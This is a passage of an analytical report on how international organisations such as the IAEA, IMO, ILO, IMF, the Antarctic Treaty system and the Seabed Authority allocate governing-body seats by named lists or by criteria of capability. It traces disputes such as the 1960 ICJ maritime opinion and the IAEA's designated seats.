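The procedure can be slow to start. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) records that the Governing Body agreed in March 2025 to discuss the process a year later. At its March–April 2026 session, it decided to make a new determination, asked for a proposal on appointing a committee of experts, and scheduled the decision for November 2026.

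Many members would rather abolish the ten seats. In 1986 the Conference adopted an amendment that would abolish them, double the Governing Body to 112 members and fill all the government seats by election, nearly all of them by region. The amendment needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including at least five of the ten states of chief industrial importance. By the early 2020s well over a hundred members had ratified it, but India and Italy were the only two of the ten that had. It was still not in force in 2026.

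The ILO's criterion therefore gives the ten states that meet it a shared veto, unlike the IAEA's and ICAO's criteria. Any six of the ten can keep the seats in existence by not ratifying an amendment to abolish them. India fought for three years to get its seat, but it has been more willing to give it up than most of the states that received theirs without a dispute.

### Whose ships? The court case of 1960

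The 1948 convention on the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (renamed the IMO in 1982) used a criterion that looked much easier to apply. The Assembly was to elect the fourteen members of the Maritime Safety Committee from countries with an important interest in maritime safety, and at least eight of them "shall be the largest ship-owning nations".

The Assembly first elected the committee in January 1959. In Lloyd's Register, the standard list of the world's ships, Liberia had the third-largest registered tonnage and Panama the eighth-largest, barely ahead of France. The Assembly passed over both and chose the United States, Britain, Norway, Japan, Italy, the Netherlands, France and West Germany as its eight large ship-owning nations. France ranked ninth and West Germany tenth.

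Most of the ships registered in Liberia and Panama belonged to foreigners, many of them American or Greek, who registered them there to save on taxes and wages. European shipping countries resented this competition. After Liberia and Panama protested, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had formed the committee as the convention required.

The governments defending the election, including Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, made two main arguments. The first was that the convention required the Assembly to elect the members, and an election implies a choice. The second was that a country was not "ship-owning" merely because foreigners' ships flew its flag. For this they cited the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies. Liberia, Panama and the United States replied that the countries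 with the eight largest fleets had a right to seats, and that tonnage on the national register was the normal way to measure a fleet.

On 8 June 1960 the court decided by nine votes to five that the Assembly had broken the convention. It reasoned in three steps:

1. The word "elected" could not cancel the words "shall be". If the Assembly could reject one of the largest ship-owning nations, the guarantee of eight seats would mean nothing. The convention took it for granted that countries with such large fleets had an important interest in safety.
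2. "Largest" could only refer to tonnage, and the organisation already used registered tonnage elsewhere. It relied on it to share out the budget, and a list of registered tonnage had been in front of the delegates when they voted.
3. Counting ships by their real owners would mean tracing the nationality of every shareholder. Registered tonnage, by contrast, was "practical, certain and capable of easy application".

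The court considered the "genuine link" irrelevant to the question and did not rule on it.

Two of the five judges in the minority wrote opinions. The court's president, Helge Klaestad of Norway, thought the convention left the Assembly some discretion and allowed it to look beyond the register. Lucio Moreno Quintana of Argentina argued that registering ships is an administrative act, while owning a merchant fleet is an economic reality.

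Moreno Quintana's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "ship-owning" better. Few people would call Liberia, which had a tiny shipping industry of its own, the third-largest ship-owning nation. But the majority had the stronger argument about how the clause was meant to work. A guaranteed seat is of little use if nobody can check who is entitled to it, and in 1959 nobody had a reliable list of the real owners.

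The opinion was not binding, but the Assembly followed it. In 1961 it dissolved the committee and elected a new one that included Liberia and Panama.

In 1965 the members adopted an amendment, in force from 1968, under which the Assembly elected eight members of the committee "from among the ten largest ship-owning States". The Assembly could now lawfully leave out two of the ten, as it had unlawfully done in 1959. A further amendment opened the committee to every member state in 1978, so membership no longer depended on how many ships a state owned.

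### The IAEA's search for a formula

Nuclear technology had no real equivalent of Lloyd's Register. Belgium's 1969 proposal was the first serious attempt to find one. As Mayhew describes it, the plan had three kinds of seat, based on installed nuclear power capacity, fuel-cycle activities, and "manifold interests in or contribution to nuclear technology". Anyone can look up installed capacity, but the third criterion is hardly clearer than "most advanced".

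Spain came much closer to a workable rule in 1982. It proposed giving the designated seats to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, using figures the agency had verified. The Board would set the number of seats by dividing the agency's total membership by an agreed factor, so the Board would grow automatically as countries joined. Spain expected 20 states to qualify for designation in 1983 and 23 by 1987, on a Board of roughly 43.

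The proposed ranking by generating capacity would have left every country in South East Asia and the Pacific tied at zero, because none had a working nuclear power plant. Australia, which held the area's designated seat, had uranium mines and a research reactor, which could count towards being "most advanced" but not towards generating capacity.

But the plan probably failed for other reasons. The United States did not want a larger Board, and developing countries were asking for more elected seats, not a better test for the designated ones. They largely ignored the formula. By 1985 Spain had replaced it with fixed numbers of seats for each area.

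A working group in 1988 looked at six ways of dividing the Board's seats among the areas:

- by the number of member states;
- by population;
- by the development of nuclear power;
- by nuclear research capability;
- by the production of source materials;
- by financial contributions.

The group's report concluded that the comparison demonstrated "the futility of adopting any single factor" as the way to an ideal Board. Governments disagreed because each favoured the measure that made its own area look important. In 1977 the United States had wanted technology and financial support to count alongside geography. Niger, a uranium producer, said it would be "absurd" if the areas that included the main producers could not make themselves heard. Bangladesh remarked that the American definition of fair geographical distribution relied on "abundance of technical knowledge".

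But the working group set itself a very demanding standard. Registered tonnage did not produce an ideal Maritime Safety Committee either. A criterion only has to be acceptable to enough governments and clear enough to apply.

### Points, weights and seventy indicators

Experts also tried combining several factors into a score. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) includes a scheme drawn up in 1989 by Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, who had extended an assessment from 1977. The scheme gave each country a mark of up to 7 on each of seven subjects and multiplied each mark by a weight.

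| Subject | Weight | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy production and industrial capability | 7 | 49 |
| Fuel cycle | 7 | 49 |
| Nuclear safety and radiation protection | 5 | 35 |
| Nuclear research | 5 | 35 |
| Contribution to international collaboration | 3 | 21 |
| Other nuclear applications | 3 | 21 |
| Production of natural uranium | 1 | 7 |

The maximum total was therefore 217. The production of source materials is the only activity that the Statute's criterion mentions specifically, but a country could earn at most 7 points for uranium, about 3 per cent of the total. One extra mark for the reactor industry was also worth 7 points, so whoever set the weights had in effect rewritten the criterion.

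The marks themselves were a matter of judgement, so a precise-looking total could conceal a great deal of opinion. Under the scheme, small differences between countries were sensibly treated as meaningless, and such countries were to count as equal. But disputes over seats are usually between countries with similar claims, so the scheme left those disputes unresolved. The experts had also taken into account suggestions from countries competing for designation, which probably made the weights less impartial.

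Belgium circulated the scheme in 1995 to a group discussing reform of the Board. The Philippines offered an alternative with thirteen criteria. It left out the ability to build nuclear weapons, on the grounds that the agency was concerned with peaceful uses, and gave high marks for a working repository for high-level waste. The Philippine ambassador added that only countries in the NPT or a comparable non-proliferation arrangement should sit on the Board. This rule would have excluded India, a designated member from the beginning. The group could not agree on any of the criteria in either paper and recommended keeping the existing practice for the time being.

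In June 1995 the Board created an expert group on the subject, open to all members. Two years later, according to the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), there was "a fair measure of support" for its criteria and indicators but no agreement on how much weight each should have. The list had about seventy indicators, which the experts sorted by how easily someone could measure them:

- about half were quantities, such as the number of power reactors or of patents;
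- nearly all the others called for a yes or no, or some kind of grade, such as whether a country could reprocess spent fuel;
- two were very hard to assess, a country's commitment to peaceful uses and its commitment to nuclear disarmament.

Views were also divided on whether to consider financial contributions or non-proliferation at all.

Nuclear electricity alone appeared in five forms: the number of reactors, total capacity, capacity per person, share of the country's power generation, and years of operating experience. This revived the ILO's old argument over size and ratios. In the mid-1990s the United States had by far the largest capacity, but Lithuania got the highest share of its electricity from nuclear power, thanks to two large Soviet-built reactors. That statistic was accurate, but nobody would have called Lithuania the world leader in atomic technology. Anyone combining different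 measures of AI capability into one ranking would face the same problem.

The Board's chairman doubted that agreement on the weights was necessary "or perhaps even possible". He proposed a package that would use the list as non-binding guidelines, enlarge the Board and assign every country to an area. The package failed, and Mayhew finds that nobody has made a comparable attempt since. Guidelines without weights might have made the Board give reasons, but they would probably have changed little, because almost any plausible candidate leads on some of the seventy indicators.

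In 1994 an IAEA working group asked whether the Board should show each year which states it had designated as world leaders and which as leaders of their areas. This more modest reform would have needed no formula, but the Board did not adopt it.

### The IMF's five largest quotas

The IMF avoided these problems by using a number it already had, each member's quota, which determines how much money the member pays in and most of its votes. Under the original rule, the five members with the largest quotas each appointed a director to the IMF's Executive Board, while other countries elected the rest, usually in groups. Nobody had to judge which economies mattered most, because the five could be read off the list of quotas. The last five to hold this right were the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. A reform that came into force in January 2016 ended the right to appoint directors,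 and all of them are now elected. The largest members lost little in practice, since each has enough votes to elect a director alone. The same reforms raised China's quota to third place and left France and Britain with identical quotas, so the old rule would have produced a tie for the fifth seat.

The quotas themselves were partly political from the start. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who devised the first formula in 1943, later recalled that his superior, Harry Dexter White, had told him roughly which quotas it should produce, with the United States first, followed by Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The formula used national income, gold reserves and trade, and Mikesell adjusted it until it gave that order. The IMF's members had the same political argument as the ILO's, but they had it when setting the quotas and did not need to repeat it each time they filled the Board.

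### What makes a criterion decidable

A criterion is decidable if people who dislike the result can still agree on what the result is. The simplest way to achieve this is to use one published number. With several numbers, someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can decide who gets a seat. The ILO reached a decision using seven numbers, but only because the League Council had the authority to impose the decision.

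A measure of importance also needs an agreed source, preferably one compiled for another purpose. Lloyd's Register served insurers and shipowners long before anyone used it to award seats. The ILO had to rely on statistics from the governments competing for seats, and new states such as Poland and Czechoslovakia had no proper figures at first.

The date of the figures can affect the ranking. Gini and the Indian delegation disagreed over whether to use figures from before or after the war, and in 1959 a few extra ships could have put France ahead of Panama. Spain's plan settled the date in advance by specifying the end of the previous year.

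The treaty should also name an arbiter whom the losing state can approach itself. Liberia and Panama could not take their case to the International Court of Justice on their own, because only an authorised body could ask for an advisory opinion. They were lucky that the Assembly, which had just voted against them, agreed to ask. ILO members have a right of appeal, but to a plenary vote rather than a judge.

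An arbiter is most useful when the treaty gives it a fairly precise criterion to interpret. The court could choose between registered tonnage and real ownership because each produced a fairly definite list of states. It would have found "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" much harder to apply, and Russia would have the same difficulty proving that ICAO's members had denied "adequate representation" to states of chief importance in air transport. Precision therefore helps a state that meets the criterion but is unpopular, and such a state most needs the guarantee.

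A precise number may still measure the wrong thing. Liberia's tonnage reflected its tax rules much more than its shipping industry. States can also change some numbers cheaply. A government can attract foreign ships to its register within a few years by charging low fees, whereas building a nuclear power plant usually takes much longer and costs billions.

An official score would also rule out arrangements that depend on leaving countries unranked, such as the designated seat that Argentina and Brazil share at the IAEA. The lower-scoring country would have no claim to the seat, and the higher-scoring one would have little reason to share it.

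A precise formula can also make a treaty harder to conclude. Governments with different ideas of importance could all sign a text with the words "most advanced", each hoping for a favourable interpretation. A formula would have let every delegation in 1956 work out before signing whether it had won or lost. A clear rule also does not stop a dissatisfied majority from changing it. The shipping states lost in court in 1960, and five years later they adopted an amendment that gave them back the choice.

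## Do criteria keep up with changes in capability?

The main argument for a criterion is that rising states can join a governing body, and declining ones can leave it, without an amendment. The IAEA is the longest test of this claim. Its Board has chosen the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" every year since 1957. The world had a handful of power reactors then and has more than 400 now. Over that time, some countries have built large nuclear industries from nothing, and others have closed theirs.

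### The designated members since 1957

The table treats the seat that Argentina and Brazil share as one seat. It leaves out the separate seats for producers and suppliers, which existed until 1973.

| Board from | "Most advanced" seats | New since the previous row | Gone since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 10 | – | – |
| 1963 | 10 | None | None |
| 1973 | 12 | West Germany, Italy | None |
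| 1977 | 12 | Egypt | South Africa |
| 2025 | 13 | China, Netherlands, South Africa | Egypt, Italy |

All ten original states are among the thirteen listed in the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025), with Russia in place of the Soviet Union. The five permanent members of the Security Council, named in the UN Charter, have been only slightly more stable.

Two states lost a settled seat in those 68 years, and in neither case had the Board found that the state's technology had fallen behind. South Africa lost its seat because of apartheid. Italy lost its seat when the Western European countries outside the top group agreed in the early 1980s to rotate it among Belgium, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, as Fischer's *History of the IAEA* recounts. Belgium took over in 1983, and the rotation continues with a somewhat different group. The IAEA's *Election of Members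 of the Board of Governors* (2024) lists Belgium, and the Netherlands replaced it a year later, although Belgium still had several times the Netherlands' nuclear capacity.

### The list and the reactors

The IAEA's own reactor database allows a rough check. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 97 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, France 63, China almost 60, Russia 27 and South Korea 26. Ukraine, Canada and Japan had about 13 each, and India, Spain and Sweden had between 7 and 8 each. Japan's figure leaves out reactors that have stood idle since the Fukushima accident of 2011. Ukraine's figure includes the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, which has produced no electricity since 2022.

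Seven of the ten largest countries by this measure are among the Board's ten world leaders. South Korea, Ukraine and Spain are missing, and Britain, Germany and the Netherlands sit in their place. Britain has about 6 gigawatts, and the Netherlands has one reactor of half a gigawatt. Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023, but the Board still designated it in 2024 and 2025.

South Korea is the clearest case of a country that the criterion has missed. When the General Conference elected it to the first Board in 1957, it had no reactor. It opened its first nuclear power station in 1978 and has since built four large reactors in the United Arab Emirates. It still has to win a seat by election, as it did in 1973, 1977, 2021 and 2023. Energy News Africa's list of the 2025–26 Board does not include it.

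Capacity is only one reasonable measure of advanced technology. Germany and the Netherlands have uranium enrichment plants and South Korea does not, so someone could defend Germany's seat on a broad reading of the Statute. The seats for area leaders are also easier to justify than they appear from the raw figures, because those states only have to be ahead of their neighbours. South Africa has the only nuclear power station in Africa. Australia has never had one, but neither has any other IAEA member in its area.

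The rotating Western European seat is much harder to defend, because the rotation cannot adjust when countries abandon nuclear power or return to it. Fischer noted in the 1990s that Italy had abandoned nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and that its four rivals for the seat had stopped building reactors or planned to close them. He wrote that they showed "few signs of embarrassment" about claiming to be leading nuclear states. He allowed that these might be decisions to wait and see, which was partly right, since Belgium and Sweden have reversed course.

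### Room for newcomers

West Germany, Italy and China all entered the top category when governments enlarged it.

West Germany and Italy based their claim on the burden of inspection as well as on technology. By the late 1960s they expected to have to open their whole nuclear industries to the IAEA under the NPT. According to Fischer, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Canada would bear most of the burden of the new inspections, and Japan and Canada already had, in effect, permanent seats. The Board could have designated West Germany under the existing rule by dropping one of the five world leaders, most likely Canada, which could not have returned as the leader of its area while the United States was among the five. Governments instead raised the number from five to nine, which took an amendment and almost three years of ratification.

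China joined the IAEA in 1984. It had tested its first nuclear weapon twenty years earlier but had no working nuclear power station until 1991. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1984) only changed the word "nine" to "ten" in two places. Its 21 sponsors included both superpowers, China, India and Pakistan. Mayhew quotes a description of the Board agreeing to it "unanimously and even without any discussion".

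A later IAEA notice with the same title gives 28 December 1989 as the date when the amendment took effect, but China had already sat on the Board for five years by then. The old wording could accommodate it with a small change in how the Board counted:

- With India among the world's nine leaders, three areas had no leader of their own, which made twelve designated seats.
- With China among the nine and India counted as the leader of its area, four areas needed a seat, which made thirteen.

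This is probably how China got in. The Board did not publish which states it placed in which group, so India did not have to accept a visible demotion. If so, the criterion adjusted without an amendment in this one case, but it did so by adding a seat, and all the existing holders kept theirs.

Countries that wanted more elected seats had been asking for them since 1977. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1984) records that the conference sent their request back to the Board for another year on 28 September 1984, the day after it approved China's amendment. Canada had questioned whether it was proper to discuss elected seats so soon after agreeing to a new designated one.

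### How South Africa lost its seat

South Africa held the designated seat for Africa and the Middle East from 1957. Fischer explains that while those regions formed one area, the only credible alternative was Israel, which the Arab members would never have accepted. The amendment that let in West Germany and Italy also moved the Middle East into an area with South Asia. South Africa opposed the amendment because the Board could then choose another African country.

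In September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review South Africa's designation. The IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976) gives two main reasons: that the apartheid government had no claim to represent Africa's interests, and that it did not cooperate at all with the rest of Africa in atomic energy. South Africa replied the same day, in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), that technology, source materials and location were the "sole criteria" and that no conference resolution could add others.

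In June 1977, the Board voted 19 to 13, with one abstention, to designate Egypt as the most advanced country in Africa. Egypt had a very modest nuclear programme and mined no uranium, while South Africa was one of the world's main uranium producers and had built its own enrichment plant. Fischer calls the decision "patently political".

Egypt was already on the Board. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1977) shows that the conference had elected it the year before for a two-year term. When Egypt moved to the designated seat, Senegal won the elected seat it left, so Africa's other states gained a place.

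South Africa was right about the text, because the Statute awards an area seat for technological advancement. The argument about cooperation has some force if an area seat is meant to represent an area. The members had a good reason to exclude the apartheid government, but no rule suited that purpose, so they declared Egypt more advanced. Unlike Liberia and Panama in the shipping dispute, South Africa never got a court's opinion on whether its exclusion was lawful.

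South Africa's return to the Board was also political. It opened its nuclear power station in 1984, which widened its nuclear lead over Egypt, but the Board kept choosing Egypt. South Africa regained the seat in 1995, after its first democratic election and with Egypt's agreement.

The case shows that the Board can remove an incumbent when enough members want to. The removal required worldwide revulsion at apartheid, a willing replacement from the same area, and a Board on which developing countries had recently gained a majority. In June 2026, the European Union objected to Russia's conduct but took note of the new list and proposed no other country for the seat.

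### The amendment of 1999

After more than twenty years of argument about the Board's size, the General Conference approved a new amendment on 1 October 1999. It would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43, raising the number of designated seats from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25.

The new text would also fix the number of designated seats for each area. Africa and Latin America would each have two, so South Africa and Egypt could hold seats at the same time, as could Argentina and Brazil. The Far East would have three, and South Korea would be the obvious choice to join China and Japan. No area would have fewer designated seats than it has now, so governments could again recognise newcomers without removing any incumbent.

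The amendment takes effect only if two thirds of the members accept it and the Board and the General Conference each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that places every member state in an area.

The list is difficult to agree on mainly because of Israel. As Mayhew recounts, Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab members in 1998 that they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia before a peace settlement. An earlier draft would have let two thirds approve the list. Slovenia, which then chaired the Board, proposed 90 per cent, and consensus within any area that a later change would affect. At 90 per cent, if everyone voted, four of the 35 Board members or nineteen of about 180 states in the conference could block the list. About twenty Arab states belong to the agency, so the Arab group could block it alone in the conference.

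The members have not agreed on a list. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft existed, some said that having one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

The other condition is no closer to being met. By 2025 the amendment had 68 acceptances and needed 120. It had gained eight since 2017, or one a year. The number needed rises as new members join, and it grew from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, an average of 1.3 a year. At these rates the amendment will never take effect, because the number needed is growing faster than the number of acceptances.

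South Korea complained in 2005 that states "should not conduct themselves indefinitely as though there were no agreement". Iran has since argued for a complete redesign of the Board, and some governments think the 1999 text no longer fits the membership. But there is little sign of organised resistance to ratification. Most governments cannot be sure of gaining anything from a larger Board, so they have no reason to spend parliamentary time on ratification.

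### States without an area

Some IAEA members cannot compete for the elected seats assigned to each area because no area group has admitted them. Davenport (2023), in *States Pass Resolution to Reform IAEA Board*, counted seventeen such members, mostly in Central Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific. The groups have little incentive to admit them, since each new member makes it harder for the others to win a seat. Davenport thinks Kazakhstan's uranium exports probably counted against it because they would make it a strong candidate. A state's neighbours therefore have more reason to keep it out as its nuclear industry grows.

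In September 2023 the conference adopted Kazakhstan's resolution by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions. China, Russia and the United States supported it. But the conference could only encourage the groups to be flexible. A group of sympathetic states then suggested that any area group that left an application unanswered should give up, on one occasion, its right to nominate a candidate for one of its seats. A separate paper proposed assigning each state to an area, with Kazakhstan in Eastern Europe and Israel in Western Europe. Neither proposal made progress.

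Kazakhstan got into the Far East group in 2025 by threatening a contested election. Just before the General Conference, it announced that it would stand for the group's elected seat, which the group had expected to give to the Philippines. After negotiations on the conference floor, the Philippines kept the seat and the group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless someone objected before the Board met in November. According to Mayhew, Kazakhstan reportedly asked for a separate decision from Kyrgyzstan's, possibly so that any refusal would be aimed openly at Kazakhstan.

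The 1999 amendment would guarantee an area to each of the twelve states that still lack one, but most of those states have not accepted the amendment.

### Why incumbents last

If the whole Board votes and all 13 designated members oppose a challenger, the challenger needs the votes of 18 of the 22 elected members, or 82 per cent.

The incumbents have good reason to support one another, because a Board that dropped Germany for closing its reactors might next question the seats of the Netherlands or Australia. The elected members would gain little from replacing Germany with South Korea, since the number of elected seats would stay the same, and the change would please one government but offend another. Adding a seat offends hardly anyone, so governments have preferred amendments, even though these are supposed to be harder.

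A challenger also has trouble proving its case. In 1962 Argentina disputed Brazil's designation for the third time, and the Board appointed three experts and asked both governments for evidence. The experts found "not sufficient basis" for calling either country the most advanced. The two governments had meanwhile settled the dispute by agreeing to take turns. When the evidence is inconclusive, the Board can keep the previous year's list, so a vague criterion helps the country that already has the seat.

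The short term makes little difference. The Board can correct its list every year, but no single year is the natural time for a difficult review, and members can always leave the problem to the next Board.

### Which newcomers get a seat

In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that whether international organisations give rising states more influence depends largely on whether dissatisfied states can turn to alternatives. He compares the World Bank and the IMF, which the same conference created in 1944 with similar voting rules. The World Bank, which has many competitors in development lending, has adjusted its members' voting shares more readily than the IMF, which has few real substitutes.

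The IAEA is closer to the IMF, because almost no other body can credibly assure the whole world about a country's nuclear material. Lipscy's theory would therefore predict a rigid Board, with exceptions for states that could credibly refuse to cooperate.

This fits the newcomers quite well. When the conference approved the enlargement in 1970, West Germany and Italy had not yet ratified the NPT, and inspections by Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, already gave them a partial alternative. China was outside the IAEA until 1984 and did not join the NPT until 1992, so other governments had reason to draw it in. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. It could hardly threaten to leave, because its industry depends on imported enriched uranium and on foreign customers who expect IAEA inspections.

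Bargaining power therefore explains the record better than capability alone. However, there are only a few cases, and West Germany and China were important enough that any sensible ranking would have included them.

### Slow technology or a closed club?

Defenders of the Board have a good argument that its list has been stable because the ranking of nuclear powers has been too. A power reactor often takes a decade to plan and build and can run for sixty years, and the skills behind it take at least as long to develop. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Canada were leaders in 1957, and all five still have substantial nuclear industries. Japan and India, which began as leaders of their areas, have become large producers in their own right. On a generous reading, eleven of the thirteen designated members clearly belong on the list, and only Germany's seat and the rotating one are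 doubtful. The mismatch between ICAO's seats and its traffic figures looks worse than the Board's.

But a stable list is weak evidence that the criterion works, because a list of names would have produced almost the same result. If the Statute had named the ten states of 1957, and governments had later added West Germany, Italy and China by amendment, the designated members would have been the same except for Egypt's years in South Africa's place and the rotation of Italy's seat.

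A better test is how the Board responded when a country's position really changed. South Korea went from having no reactors to ranking in the top six by any measure of reactor capacity, but the Board did not designate it. Italy and Germany both gave up nuclear power, but Italy had already lost its settled seat for other reasons, and Germany has kept its seat. China's rise led to a seat, but only after the Board found a way to add one. The Board did not replace a declining state with a rising one in any of these cases, although a criterion is supposed to make that possible.

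This procedure has done the Board little harm because nuclear technology changes slowly. South Korea took about four decades to become a major producer, and leaving it out has made the list wrong by one or two seats. The same procedure would produce a badly outdated list much sooner in a field where the leaders change every few years.

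## How have treaties combined names and criteria?

A treaty can fill some seats by name and others by criteria. The IAEA's original Statute named four uranium producers and used a criterion, "most advanced", for other members. Other treaties have mixed names and criteria more thoroughly. The Antarctic Treaty gives its founders a lasting say in decisions and requires later members to qualify for one. The rules of the International Seabed Authority include a criterion that only one state can ever meet, because it refers to a single day in 1994. Two arms-control treaties reserve part of each region's seats for its most capable states. The charter of the Board of Peace, founded in 2026, offers longer membership in return for money.

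### Twelve names and a research test

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 sets the continent aside for peaceful purposes, above all science. It created no council. All 58 parties may attend the yearly Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, but only the 29 consultative parties take part in its decisions. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Only they may appoint inspectors, who have access to every station on the continent.

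Article IX, in the text printed in Britain's *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967* (1967), provides two routes to this status. The twelve governments named in the preamble have it automatically: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Chile, France, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. A state that joins later has it only "during such time as" it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there". The article gives setting up a scientific station and sending a scientific expedition as examples of such activity.

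All twelve founders had worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, so the list of names reflected a kind of test. They had to pass it only once, and *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty* (Pannatier, 1994) notes that they keep their right to take part in decisions whatever they do or fail to do. Belgium had no station of its own between 1967 and 2009 and kept its full decision-making rights throughout.

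For the others, "during such time as" ought to mean that a state loses its consultative status when its research lapses. However, *Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status* (2016) found that the parties had never agreed on how to check. Because they decide by consensus, a state would also have to consent to its own exclusion. The parties have accepted eighteen more states since 1977, and all still have their status except East Germany, which ceased to exist in 1990.

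The treaty does not specify who applies the test. When Poland became the first later member to claim the status, in 1977, Britain thought the existing parties should decide whether to admit it, while the United States thought they should only acknowledge that it had met the condition. The American view prevailed (Shibata, 2024, *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process*), but every consultative party still had to agree to the acknowledgement, so the distinction made almost no difference to an applicant.

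For years the parties to the Antarctic Treaty generally expected an applicant for consultative status to have built a station. They relaxed this expectation for Brazil and India in 1983, when developing countries at the UN were attacking the treaty as a closed club. In 1989 they could not agree on whether to grant the status to Ecuador or the Netherlands. Ecuador set up a station in March 1990, and both countries gained the status that November, although the Netherlands had only used other countries' facilities.

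A station is easy to verify but a poor measure of research. The 2016 study compared each country's scientific papers with the number of beds at its stations and found a range of 0.29 to 41.3 papers per bed over five years. Most stations also stand on the scarce ice-free coast where penguins and seals breed. The criterion therefore encouraged governments to build stations that were not always needed for science, in places the parties were trying to protect.

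### Why Canada, Belarus and Türkiye are still waiting

The consultative parties had accepted fifteen of the eighteen newcomers by the end of 1990. The most recent, the Czech Republic, gained consultative status in 2014.

Belarus applied for consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty in 2019, and Canada applied in 2021. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) reports that the two applications became linked after Russia invaded Ukraine with support from Belarus. Ukraine, a consultative party since 2004, opposed Belarus's application. Seventeen other parties sided with Ukraine in 2024, according to the National Antarctic Scientific Center's *The Antarctic Treaty blocked the political initiatives of the Russian Federation*, a Ukrainian government account. China and Russia have blocked Canada's application, according to Daily Maverick's *Japan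 repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026).

The official report of the 2024 meeting, which Shibata quotes, gives reasons for both refusals. Many parties thought agreement on Belarus was impossible "under current political circumstances", and others doubted the quality of its science. Some parties thought Canada supported Antarctic science but had reported too few activities of its own on the continent.

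The objection to Canada has some basis in the treaty, which requires research in Antarctica, where Canada has no station. But Canadian scientists published 713 Antarctic papers between 2011 and 2015, when the median consultative party produced 397 and the Czech Republic 153. The Soviet Union and China had also accepted the Netherlands in 1990, although it had no station. Canada would probably have met less resistance if nobody had been blocking Belarus.

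Ukraine and some European governments have cited Article X to defend the refusal of Belarus. It requires parties to try to prevent activities in Antarctica that are contrary to the treaty's principles, and the treaty's preamble refers to the UN Charter, which forbids aggression. Shibata considers this reasoning "extremely tenuous" and warns that other parties could use it against any applicant they accuse of violating the Charter. The reasoning also applies only to applicants, so Russia, which launched the invasion, keeps its right to take part in decisions as the successor to a state named in the preamble.

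In May 2026 the parties met in Hiroshima and considered applications from Canada, Belarus and Türkiye. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) records that they judged each candidate "on its own merit" but reached no consensus on any. Türkiye seemed to come close to acceptance in private negotiations, according to the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*. The Odessa Journal reports that India argued for accepting all the applicants or none. Admitting all three together might well be the quickest way to admit Canada and Türkiye, but Ukraine would have to accept Belarus too. The parties will probably return to the applications, and to a delayed one from Colombia, in Incheon in May 2027.

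An applicant has no guaranteed way to appeal, because under Article XI a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it consents. Canada, for example, could not take Russia there without Russia's agreement.

### The largest economy on 16 November 1994

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its Assembly elects a Council of 36 for four-year terms. The International Seabed Authority (2026) sets out the five groups of seats:

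- **Group A:** four states that account for more than 2 per cent of world consumption or net imports of the minerals found on the seabed, such as copper and nickel;
- **Group B:** four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining;
- **Group C:** four major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land;
- **Group D:** six developing states with special interests, such as island states and those with large populations;
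- **Group E:** eighteen states chosen for geographical balance.

Two states are guaranteed a place in Group A if they want it. One is the state with the largest economy in Eastern Europe, at present Russia. The other is the state that had the largest economy "on the date of entry into force of the Convention", 16 November 1994. That state is the United States, and no later change in the world economy can alter this, so the clause has the same effect as naming the United States.

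The original 1982 convention reserved the place for the largest consumer of the minerals, without fixing a date. Under that rule, the United States would have lost its guarantee by now. On the Authority's figures for 2020 to 2024, China accounted for 50.6 per cent of world consumption, Indonesia 9 per cent and the United States 4.3 per cent. The Eastern European clause has no date, so Russia would lose its guarantee if another economy in the region overtook it.

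Governments added the dated clause in a 1994 agreement that rewrote the convention's mining rules, mainly to persuade the United States and other industrial countries to join. Ronald Reagan had refused to sign the convention, partly because he thought it gave the United States too little say over mining. Bill Clinton's government signed the agreement in July 1994 and sent it and the convention to the Senate that October, according to the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994).

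The US Senate has never voted on UNCLOS or the 1994 agreement on implementing its Part XI. The United States was still a provisional member of the International Seabed Authority when the first Council was elected in 1996, and it took a seat. *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (Centre for International Law, 1994) allowed provisional membership only until 16 November 1998 at the latest, and the United States has not been a member since it ended.

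Other large consumers and importers can fill the United States' place, so it did not stay empty. The International Seabed Authority's *Election to Fill Vacancies in the Council* (2026) lists China, Italy, Japan and Russia as the members of Group A in 2026. If the United States joined and asked for its place, one of the states without a guarantee would have to give up its seat. This is more practical than the League of Nations' arrangement, which left the American seat unused.

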